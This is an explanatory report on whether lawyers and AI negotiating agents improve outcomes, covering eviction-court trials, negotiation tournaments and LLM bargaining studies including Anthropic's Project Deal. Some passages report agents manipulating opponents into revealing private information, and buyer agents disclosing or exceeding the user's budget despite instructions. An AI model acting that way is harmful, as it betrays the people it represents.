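Another possibility is that the full-time lawyers in the Housing Court trial did too little with their extra hours. They aimed for settlements, filed few motions and seldom demanded a jury. In slides on the two trials, Greiner and colleagues describe these lawyers' style as "facilitative, deal-brokering" and that of the District Court lawyers as "aggressive, confrontational, scary." The District Court lawyers had also screened for cases where they thought a lawyer would change the result, while the Housing Court office had not.

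The courts also differed. In the Housing Court, employees called Housing Specialists mediated, investigated the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Only 7 of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence. Tenants there may have needed lawyers less, or lawyers may have had less opportunity to affect the outcome. People were not randomly assigned to the courts, so the researchers call their comparison of the two speculative.

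### Where lawyers added little

Greiner and colleagues found a precedent in a 1972 study by Stapleton and Teitelbaum, who randomly selected young people accused of delinquency in two courts and offered them lawyers. The offer reduced the share found delinquent from 56 to 40 percent in one court but had no discernible effect in the other. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the lack of effect to the second court's informal procedure and dominant judge, who could discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

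Results were also disappointing in appeals over unemployment benefits, where an offer of representation did not clearly improve claimants' chances of winning and delayed their cases. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied 207 people who had sought help with appeals to administrative law judges from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a well-regarded law school clinic. Offers of representation were assigned at random. The trial could not determine all the effects of actually having a representative, so it doesn't prove that representation is useless in such appeals. If many people without the offer found help elsewhere, for instance, the offer would have changed little even if representation worked.

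The delay matters more for a person claiming unemployment benefits than it would for a tenant facing eviction. Representation in New York eviction cases lengthened the time to judgment by almost three months, but the tenant usually has a home in the meantime, and even a tenant who loses has more time to find somewhere else to live. A person waiting for unemployment benefits goes without that money until the case is decided. An AI agent that learned from eviction cases to delay could therefore hurt someone who is waiting to be paid.

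Even in eviction cases, the evidence is mixed. In *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) cite a large randomised trial in California, published in 2020, that found essentially no effect on the likelihood of an eviction order. They suggest that New York's programme may have worked differently, or that people who join a trial may differ from those who use a lawyer under a citywide programme. The estimates from different places differ too much to give a single figure for how much a lawyer changes the outcome.

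### What lawyers contribute

Rebecca Sandefur's *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015) combined 17 studies from more than four decades, covering about 18,000 cases, to work out what lawyers do that changes results. Few of the studies could have been randomised, since Greiner and colleagues had counted only three earlier randomised trials of civil legal help in the United States. Sandefur, a sociologist, therefore calculated ranges for the lawyers' effect rather than a single estimate, and concluded that it was "potentially very large."

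Sandefur distinguishes lawyers' substantive expertise (knowledge of law and procedure) from their relational expertise (skill in dealing with a court's people and routines). Much of lawyers' effect came from guiding people through procedures that are simple for a lawyer, and from getting courts to follow their own rules. If lawyers won mainly through difficult legal argument, they should instead make the most difference in legally complicated cases. In a University of Illinois release, Sandefur describes officials who see a lawyer arrive and think "maybe we should actually use the law while we're making this decision." For this to happen, it may be enough that someone in the room would notice a missing document and object.

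The Manhattan trial fits this account well, since volunteers with no background in housing law made a large difference. Staff told Seron and colleagues that the lawyers worked out how much rent tenants really owed, negotiated time to pay it and obtained rent reductions for late or missing repairs. They also pursued the welfare office when it had paid too little or sent the money to the wrong landlord. These tasks are hard for most tenants, but they require bookkeeping and persistence more than courtroom argument. The researchers also say that the mere presence of a lawyer may have mattered most.

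In New York's later programme, having a lawyer lowered the share of tenants with a judgment for failing to appear after an initial answer by 7.8 percentage points, and the share with a judgment based on a settlement by 22.6 points. Tenants without lawyers often settle after a hurried conversation with the landlord's lawyer in a courthouse corridor, and the judge then turns the agreement into a judgment. Lawyers may therefore help partly by stopping clients from signing these agreements. Courts were also more likely to later cancel a judgment against a tenant who had a lawyer.

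This evidence doesn't settle how much each kind of expertise contributes, because random assignment determined only whether tenants got a lawyer's whole package of services, not whether they got one part of it, such as a lawyer's presence without the lawyer's knowledge.

### What an agent could take over

If much of the gain comes from simple procedure, an AI agent should be able to provide a good part of it. It can read the summons, track the deadline, draft the answer, and compare the tenant's total payments with the landlord's claim. It can also check a proposed settlement for money the tenant doesn't owe before the tenant signs. A tenant could use it on a phone in the corridor without anyone's permission, unless the court restricts phones.

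Forms alone may not be enough, however. Everyone sued in the District Court trial was offered help with an answer, and 62 percent of the comparison group still lost their homes. LegalAidResearch, an online collection of legal aid studies, summarises a California study in which all the tenants had help drafting a response to an eviction suit. That help had no measurable effect on how their cases ended, though the evidence is weaker because the study was not randomised.

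These studies also leave out the people for whom a simple response might matter most. Seron and colleagues recruited tenants who were already in line to answer. The Massachusetts tenants had phoned a legal aid office, and the unemployment claimants had sought help. New York's programme usually reached tenants at their first court date, so it had no effect on how many never answered. If an agent got people to answer in debt courts, where most defendants default, it would be doing something these trials barely measured. One encouraging sign comes from Kansas City, which began giving tenants lawyers in June 2022. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (2026) compares the city with neighbouring municipalities before and after that date, and finds that the programme reduced both default and eviction judgments.

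Appearing in court is harder to automate. Eviction cases in New York can require several appearances, and a lawyer can repeatedly go on the tenant's behalf. An AI agent can remind tenants of their court dates, but a reminder won't help those who can't leave work.

An agent also lacks a lawyer's right to speak for someone in court. Seron and colleagues point out that even a paralegal cannot argue for a client before a judge. An agent could give the tenant the exact rule and a written objection to hand in. That might prompt a careless court to check its paperwork, or the judge might pay no more attention than before. We can't tell which from the trials of human lawyers, because none of them tested whether good advice helps when an unrepresented tenant presents it to the court.

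In the Massachusetts District Court study, 74 percent of the comparison group demanded a jury, nearly as many as in the group offered lawyers. Yet the group offered lawyers kept their homes far more often. A plausible explanation is that landlords took the demand more seriously when a lawyer was ready to try the case. An agent can add a jury demand to a form with almost no effort, but the demand improves the tenant's alternative to settling only if the tenant could go through with the trial.

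For most people, though, the realistic alternative to an agent is no help at all. Even in New York, where the law promises lawyers to poor tenants, thousands of eligible tenants appear in housing court without adequate representation, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Evictions Up, Representation Down*. The report attributes this to the city underfunding the organisations that provide the lawyers. *No Right to Counsel* (von Geldern and Martin, 2025) argues that programmes like New York's have greatly increased representation but need to reduce the burden of learning about legal aid, meeting its requirements and coping with the stress. An agent already on a person's phone could remove some of that burden, including by finding a human lawyer.

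### When everyone has a lawyer

A trial with a few hundred tenants is too small to change the housing market, but if every tenant who might be evicted gets a lawyer, landlords have a reason to change what they charge. Collinson and colleagues tested for this effect in New York by comparing advertised rents on either side of zip code boundaries, before and after one side got a programme that provided lawyers. Rents rose by $6 to $17 a month in the first year and by $22 to $38 in the second, or 0.9 to 1.6 percent after two years. They rose more in areas with more evictions. The economists found no sign that landlords screened new tenants more strictly or let their buildings deteriorate.

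A longer case gives the tenant more time in the home, sometimes without paying rent. The landlord loses that rent and faces legal fees and trouble that benefit no tenant. Collinson and colleagues put the landlord's total cost at no less than $14 to $18 per tenant per month, which they consider conservative. Weighing higher rents against the benefits of representation, including its value as insurance for people who lose income, they estimated that tenants as a whole ended up worse off by nearly $12 a month per household. The benefits in court would have to be more than twice as large to reverse that result.

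The rent increases come fairly directly from the listings, while the $12 figure depends on a model and on Cassidy and Currie's estimates of what lawyers achieve. Other cities may respond differently because about half of New York's rental units have some form of rent regulation, but the economists found broadly similar effects on rents in Connecticut. Abramson (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the rental market. In that model, making eviction harder raises rents and leaves people worse off, while help with paying the rent does better because fewer tenants fall behind.

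These calculations may miss a benefit to tenants whose landlords decide not to sue, who gain more than tenants who win in court. Eviction filings in New York fell from 247,000 in 2013 to 118,000 in 2024, and the NYC Comptroller thinks landlords probably stopped bringing frivolous and repeated cases because tenants had more protection. But many other things changed too, including New York's eviction laws in 2019 and again during the pandemic. Cassidy and Currie found little evidence that landlords had changed which cases they filed in the programme's first years.

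Universal representation also shifts money among tenants, because everyone who rents a newly advertised flat pays the higher rent, while only tenants whom landlords sue gain in court. Whether AI agents would also push up rents depends partly on how they win. Correcting an inflated claim for arrears costs the landlord only money that the tenant never owed. But three more months of litigation cost the landlord rent and fees, and if agents made such delays routine, other tenants would probably pay some of that cost.

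## What do negotiation competitions show about skill and position?

Researchers run tournaments between negotiating programs, and the results help separate an agent's skill, which affects its share of the surplus, from its position, which depends on its alternatives to a deal. The same program can play both sides, whereas a trial of legal help in eviction cases can't show how a tenant would have done as the landlord.

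### How a tournament works

Before a negotiation starts, the organisers give each agent a private utility function, a rule that scores every possible deal from that agent's point of view. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job candidate and an employer must agree on salary (high or low) and office days (many or few). The candidate gets 0.7 points for a high salary and 0.3 for few office days. The employer gets 0.8 for many office days and 0.2 for a low salary. A high salary with many office days gives the candidate 0.7 and the employer 0.8, while a low salary with few office days gives them 0.3 and 0.2. Both would prefer the first deal, but neither knows the other's scores, so they have to find it through their offers.

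The agents usually take turns. One makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. If they reach the deadline, often a fixed number of turns, without agreeing, they get a score set by the organisers, which is often zero. An agent that concedes quickly gets poor deals, but it will reach few deals if it never concedes. In round-robin play, every agent meets every other one, so a single easy opponent does little to improve anyone's ranking.

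### The same program in two roles

The International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run tournaments of this kind since 2010. It began with 7 participants and has now had more than 850. The classic contests were mostly negotiations between two agents over a fixed set of issues, and later ones added a simulated supply chain. In 2025 the organisers let people at a conference negotiate against agents, and they expect to run a human-agent league in 2027.

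*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag et al., 2026) describes a main league in which a "centre" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents one after another. The centre might be a job hunter talking to a series of employers, or a buyer seeking ten units of a product from several sellers. The joint winners, RUFL and SAC Agent, scored 0.714 and 0.733 as the centre but 0.084 and 0.064 as an edge.

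Skill can't explain that gap, because the same program played both sides. Position might, since the centre could move on to another counterparty, but the scoring makes this hard to judge. A job hunter, at the centre, scores the value of its best deal. If five employers agree to deals worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the job hunter scores 0.7, although the average deal is worth 0.42. Aydoğan and colleagues don't explain how they score the edge agents. If an employer scored only when the job hunter took its job, four of the five would get nothing however well they negotiated.

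The centre's rule is realistic enough because real job hunters also take one job and turn down the rest, which is much of why having several offers helps. But the two roles may be scored on different scales, so we can't tell from the figures how much better it is to be in the centre.

Comparing agents within a role is safer than comparing them across roles, and in that comparison elaborate planning seems to have added little. RUFL, which built a tree of the deals it might still make later and estimated their value, tied with SAC Agent, which ignored later deals and used machine learning to decide how fast to concede.

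Simple rules did even better in the supply-chain league, where each agent runs a factory and negotiates with many suppliers and customers at once. For the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb suited to the setting instead of complex models of their opponents. The winner of the harder track refused any price that would not cover its expected manufacturing and storage costs. In the easier track, the 2024 winner still had the highest score a year later, and the top four scores were all between 1.0892 and 1.0915.

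An even simpler strategy, MiCRO, ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself and moves one step down the list only when the other side makes a new offer. It doesn't try to learn about its opponent. Yet when Dave de Jonge tested MiCRO in 2022, it outperformed the strongest entrants from four ANAC contests, as described in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026). The scenarios had regularities that made cleverer strategies unnecessary.

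If a simple rule does as well as anything else, a more expensive agent has no advantage in skill, which is mildly good news for anyone using a free one. It is unclear how many real negotiations are simple enough for this to hold.

### When only the instructions differ

ANAC entrants write programs, but in a competition that MIT held in February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote only instructions in ordinary language. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so nobody could win by having a stronger model. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) summarises the resulting PNAS paper, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

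The agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, what impression it made on the other agent, and how few messages it needed. Warm agents generally did better than aggressive ones because they reached more deals. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms, but their negotiations broke down more often.

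One agent, "The Art of the Deal," had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to put building rapport first, then use what it had learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

In an invented example of this trade-off, an aggressive agent gains 60 per deal but closes only half its negotiations, so it averages 30 per negotiation. A warmer agent gains 45 per deal and closes nine in ten, so it averages 40.5. For a person negotiating only once, the consequences of failing to agree matter as well as the average. Someone who badly needs a flat has more reason to avoid a breakdown than someone who is only curious about the price.

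The organisers didn't assign warmth at random, so the entrants who asked for it may also have written better instructions in other respects. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to rudeness.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh, however, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold or disrespectful. For example, a tenant with nowhere else to go can't walk away from a rude landlord. An institution's agent might therefore be able to bargain harshly at little risk, while the tenant's agent would still have to be pleasant.

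In nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before making any offers. An agent can therefore prepare as carefully as a repeat player, but only if its user or provider thinks to ask for it. Some other entries did well by manipulating the opposing agent into revealing private information, which is a risk for anyone whose agent has been given their maximum price.

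### A market where agreed deals can fall through

Most tournaments count a deal as soon as two agents agree. In a real market, a customer may agree on a price with one firm and then find a lower price elsewhere. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues built this possibility into a simulated freight market, where shippers hire carriers to truck their goods. All four researchers work for a company that develops freight negotiation software, and the market's prices are synthetic.

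They wrote nine negotiating programs, each with a shipper and a carrier version, and entered them all in the same market. Every shipper bargained with every carrier, and each side had six turns. A matching procedure then decided which agreed deals would go ahead. Each shipper applied first to the carrier that had agreed to the lowest price. A carrier with several applicants kept the one paying most and rejected the others, who applied to their next choice. This continued until every shipper was matched or had no carriers left to try. A carrier could therefore agree on a high price and still end up with an empty truck and a score of zero.

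The researchers ran the market with nine programs on each side, then with two carriers removed, then with two shippers removed, rotating which two were missing. The table shows how often four of the carriers found a customer and how far above the route's reference price their prices were on average, counting rounds without a customer as zero.

| Carrier program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
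|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from one-on-one negotiations | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Searched over guesses about its opponent | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| Learned by imitating another program | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Followed the simplest rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The program in the first row had practised against one opponent at a time, and its reward depended only on closing a deal at a good price. During that practice, it had never lost a customer to a rival after agreeing on a price. This didn't matter when trucks were scarce, and the program earned more than any other carrier. But when customers were scarce, they went to cheaper rivals, and the program found a customer in only 16 percent of rounds.

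The program had not changed, so its losses came from the change in the market. But the imitating program did much better after the same change, and carriers differed clearly in skill throughout, with at least 27 of the 36 pairwise comparisons statistically significant in each market. The simplest rules, which had done so well in ANAC's older scenarios, won many customers here by selling too cheaply.

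Shippers are closer to the position of an individual customer, and the market affected their earnings more than the choice of program did. In the balanced market, eight of the nine shipper programs earned between $1,039 and $1,125 a round. When carriers were scarce, the same eight earned between $779 and $892, a drop of 16 to 31 percent each. Switching from the worst of these eight programs to the best would have gained a shipper $86 in the balanced market, while the loss of two carriers cost each of the eight at least $170. For most of them, earnings fell mainly because they went without a truck more often, rather than because trucks became more expensive.

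The ninth shipper program was faulty. It opened with an offer close to the most it could afford, and carriers accepted at once. In the balanced market, it earned at least $250 less than any of the others. But it finished fifth when trucks were scarce, because overpaying is a less serious mistake if the alternative is to go without. It found a truck in 81 percent of those rounds, compared with 63 to 71 percent for its rivals.

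De Avila-Armenta and colleagues stress that no shipper program was significantly better than any other once carriers were scarce. This doesn't show that scarcity wiped out the value of skill, because the tests couldn't tell eight of the nine programs apart in the balanced market either. All eight significant comparisons between shippers in that market involved the ninth program, which was faulty. Shippers were also randomly assigned to routes with reference prices anywhere from $800 to $3,000, and this variation may have hidden modest differences in haggling.

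The researchers also tested nine language models alongside three of their programs. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the language models did significantly worse in 32 and significantly better in none. These were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, run on a single workstation with one fixed prompt, and they were far weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026. One of them, Llama 3.3, still earned more as a shipper than any of the programs, though the difference may be due to chance. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* reports that its purpose-built language agents outperformed trained MBAs.

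The result is therefore weak evidence about what language models can do, but it suggests that a general-purpose assistant may lose to software written for one kind of negotiation. Institutions can justify the cost of such software more easily than individuals can.

### Using an alternative

An agent gains little from a good alternative that it ignores. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes a transcript from a test with three possible buyers. The untrained seller agent accepted $19.00 for an item that cost $18.75 and never approached another buyer, whose budget was $40.11.

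In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) studied buyers with few alternatives, using a set of scenarios called BargainArena. Five OpenAI and Google models bargained with one another over cameras, shoes and other goods. The buyer's score, with a maximum of about 3, depended on the price and how closely the product matched the buyer's preferences. A failed negotiation scored zero.

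When the seller was a monopolist, buyers' average scores fell by 0.10 with one product on offer and by 0.13 with several. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 3 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Oh and colleagues conclude that monopoly gives sellers more leverage and raises prices, as it does in human markets.

They describe the effect as consistent across models, but their figures are more mixed. GPT-4o-mini's score didn't fall when there was one product. When there were several, the whole decline in completed deals came from Google's two models. Since failed deals count as zero, part of the drop in scores comes from lost deals rather than higher prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports the same monopoly figures in a larger benchmark, so the second paper doesn't confirm the first.

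The monopoly also existed only in the models' instructions. Every scenario had one buyer and one seller, and the researchers changed only the description of the market. Their test therefore measures how a model reacts when it is told that it has no one else to deal with.

Skill mattered more in a smaller test from the same work. When the seller opened at $550 for a camera, Gemini 1.5 Pro bought it for $445 on average, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $481. Making the first offer lowered Pro's price to $423 but didn't help Flash, which paid $486.

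Other researchers found that language models hardly respond to leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side has more power. The people adapted to the situation, while the models made extreme offers and then moved toward the same fixed points regardless of their leverage.

An agent like that might serve a person in a weak position rather well, since bad alternatives alone wouldn't make it give in. But it could waste the advantage of someone in a stronger position. In the earlier example of the customer with two service providers, the saving from easier switching depends on the agent taking the option to leave into account, and on the firm believing that the agent will use it.

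### What tournament rules hold equal

To rank entrants fairly, organisers have to remove most of the advantages that institutions have. ANAC averages an agent's results in the two roles, so no agent wins by drawing the better one. In the MIT competition's price negotiations, the organisers measured an agent's gain over its outside option, so having a good alternative did not raise its score. These rankings measure skill reasonably well but don't measure the value of position, so evidence on position has to come from comparing roles or markets, as the freight researchers did.

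Some advantages don't appear in any of the contests. No entrant writes the contract the other side has to sign, or holds a deposit while the other side argues for its return. An agent in these contests can walk away from a bad offer, but it can't announce in advance that it won't deal with other agents, as a restaurant-booking service can.

The competitions also don't deliberately give any entrant a larger budget, although the freight tournament came close to testing the effect of one by accident. The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers tried was too big for their workstation's graphics card and took about 92 seconds to respond, when the limit was 90. It therefore forfeited almost every negotiation and found a partner in only 2.5 percent of rounds. The researchers blame their hardware and say a better machine could have changed the result.

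## What does a person lose when the other side has the better agent?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the AI company ran in December 2025, in which 69 employees in its San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings with one another. Unlike in most tournaments between negotiating programs, the participants took the traded goods home. The company also secretly tested what happened to people whose agents ran on a weaker model.

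### A market among colleagues

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic later paid participants this amount as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel, and they couldn't consult the people they represented.

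Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Only one run counted, an all-Opus one, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for the same snowboard the buyer already owned, and people then met to exchange the goods.

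The same people offered the same belongings in every run, and the models were assigned at random, so Anthropic could estimate what difference the model made to a given person or item. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
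| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a lot, since participants in the run that counted averaged only 5.4, purchases and sales combined. Some of the extra deals may have been for items that Haiku users wanted and missed out on as a result.

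The price effects are 20 to 22 percent of the median price ($12), or 12 to 13 percent of the mean ($20.05). The mean is the fairer comparison because the effects are also averages. Individual items could differ by much more. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Measuring the loss as a percentage of the price also understates how much of the bargaining surplus a person loses. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $25 (both limits are invented). The surplus is the $10 between those limits, so a buyer who pays $2.45 more loses about a quarter of it.

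Agents chose whom to trade with, so part of the price advantage may have come from finding better opportunities rather than haggling better. Anthropic warns that its estimates may overstate the effect for this reason. The person with the weaker agent paid more in either case, so the distinction matters less to them.

Instructions seemed to matter much less than the model. Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one. Sellers who wanted a tough agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, toughness had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices, and it didn't help buyers or improve the chance of a sale. Instructions made a clear difference in the MIT competition, where everyone used the same model, but those entrants had set out to write a winning strategy. That is a stronger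 test of machine fluency than a preference mentioned in a short interview.

### Would people notice?

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to realise they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal was balanced and 1 and 7 meant it was unfair to one side or the other. The average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run.

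This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. The 17 to 11 split could easily be chance, but it could also come from a real preference for Opus. Even if 70 percent of people would prefer Opus's results, a sample of 28 would produce a statistically significant majority only about half the time. The fairness averages may also hide unfair deals. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent that got deals favoring its own side in both roles would push the ratings in opposite directions, and the average would stay near 4.

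Still, these participants had an unusually good chance to notice, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs. An ordinary user sees one result and has nothing to compare it with. Someone whose agent gets $20 off a bill will probably be pleased, even if a better agent would have gotten $35 off. People who can't tell that their agent is weak have no reason to replace it, so competition between providers may do little to improve the agents.

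However, Project Deal had no comparison group of people who haggled for themselves, so it measures only what people lose by having Haiku instead of Opus. A Haiku user may still have done better than someone with no agent, who might never have listed the bike.

### How weaker agents lost money

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models in an earlier simulation closer to shopping, where they haggled over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The researchers gave both sides the retail price, but gave only the seller the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer its budget. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

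To measure the cost of a mismatch, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak, then looked at 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When both agents were strong, the average discount off the retail price was 6.1 percent. Against the same strong seller, buyers using GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model paid about 2 percent more than a strong buyer, and those using a larger Qwen model paid 1.1 percent more. When the seller was weak and the buyer strong, the seller received 7 to 14 percent less.

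The figures for sellers' losses measure what buyers paid, although Zhu and colleagues describe the losses as lost profit. A seller must also cover the wholesale cost, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so real estate dominated these averages.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. Changing the buyer's model, with GPT-3.5 as the seller, changed it by at most 2.6 points. If real shops are similar, a customer loses little by using a cheaper agent, but also can't do much to offset an improvement in the shop's agent. In Project Deal, however, the stronger model was worth nearly as much to a buyer as to a seller.

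Zhu and colleagues also identified several ways in which agents lost money without being outwitted:

- **Exceeding the budget.** The small Qwen model broke its budget in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent, while the stronger models stayed at or below 3 percent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to $900. These errors were most common when the budget was small, so they would hurt people with little money most.
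- **Revealing the budget.** Sellers often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyer agents answered, although their instructions were to keep the figure private unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that number, and some buyers ended up paying more than the retail price.
- **Settling early.** Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly 9 points lower with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of that difference is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't make a deal without a discount.
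- **Haggling endlessly.** Some buyer agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until they reached the limit of 30 rounds. This was most common with the small Qwen model on low budgets.

A provider could prevent some of these losses without making the agent a better negotiator. For example, an ordinary program can block any payment above the user's limit. It is harder to stop an agent from revealing the limit in conversation. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 newer models that anyone can download, and they revealed the user's limit to the other side in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. In one case, an internet provider had offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that it needed at least $145, and the deal closed at $145.

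Liu programmed the other side to exploit such a slip every time, which today's language models often fail to do. Against that program, one revealing sentence cut a careful scripted agent's average gain from 0.70 of the best achievable result to zero. When two language models negotiated, the loss was about 0.3, counting only cases where the original negotiation had revealed nothing and both it and the altered version ended in a deal.

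### "Better" depends on the role

Stronger models have not converged on one good way of bargaining. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (December 2025), Ríos, Manrique and colleagues tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in three simple games. In one game, the seller valued an item at 40 and the buyer at 60, leaving a surplus of 20. Each model played 120 games in each role.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to get more than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but clearly did worse as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although its scores on general tests of ability are close to those of the full GPT-4.1, which bargained much better. A user who chose an agent by its general test scores could therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

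Opening offers strongly predicted final prices. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played against itself, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.91, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by opening offer and by final price gave the same order. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet it was 0.78. Models also tended to open with round numbers such as 50, whatever the item was worth to them. These correlations suggest an advantage for whoever names the first number, though they don't prove that a bolder opening would have won a better price. In most shops, the firm names the first number by setting the list price.

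Later work complicates the idea that the more capable agent wins. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of goods and the total payment, and only the buyer knew what demand to expect. When two OpenAI models swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the division of the surplus changed by about 17 percentage points, in favour of the stronger model.

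Most of that swing seems to come from the seller's model. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent of the surplus, compared with 37.9 percent for a buyer using GPT-5.2. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern, but in their study the seller had the private information, while in this one the buyer did. Private information alone therefore can't explain why the seller's model matters more.

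When models from different companies negotiated, their capability poorly predicted how much of the surplus they kept. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models. Google's best model kept 48 percent as a seller and 67 percent as a buyer. Liang and Xu conclude that Project Deal's result, which came from two models made by one company, doesn't carry over to negotiations between different companies' models.

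The patience written into the agents' instructions mattered far more than any of this. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with delay. Those figures accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus. A user in a hurry could tell an agent to bargain as if there were no rush. But both agents in the experiment knew and believed the figures, while a real insurer may doubt that a claimant can wait.

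In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees at six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about the people they represented, and better negotiating is of limited use to someone whose agent is trying to get the wrong book. After a five-minute chat, an agent shown two books identified the one its user preferred 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

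### Does the gap close as all agents improve?

Some losses depend on an agent's absolute ability and others on its ability relative to the other side's. Going over budget is a loss of the first kind, because an agent that can stay within its budget can do so even when the other side has a better agent. Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. This kind of loss should mostly disappear as cheap models reach the level of today's strong ones.

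A contest over the surplus is different, because one side's larger share is the other's smaller one. In a simple model of such a contest, an agent with skill *s* facing one with skill *r* obtains

*share = s ÷ (s + r)*

Suppose the firm and the customer split the gains from a deal in proportion to their agents' skill. If the firm's agent has a skill of 3 and the customer's has 2, the firm gets 60 percent. If progress multiplies both skills by ten, to 30 and 20, the firm still gets 60 percent. But if progress adds 8 to each, making them 11 and 10, the firm's share falls to about 52 percent. So when both agents improve, the gap between the two sides' shares can persist or shrink.

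The gap may narrow somewhat. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. It also cites theoretical work by the same researchers in which models trained on ever-larger budgets and models trained on a constant budget converge in the long run on several common measures, including tests with a maximum score. Simple haggling has a similar limit, since no amount of skill can push a firm below the lowest price it would accept. If both agents bargained as well as possible, the remaining gap would come from differences in patience, information and outside options.

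In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with suppliers. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first price scores 0.50, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811 and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596. By this measure, the best model gained about three times as much from haggling as the worst, though no model got prices down to the suppliers' costs. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so a user who checked only whether the agent reached one would see almost no difference between the models.

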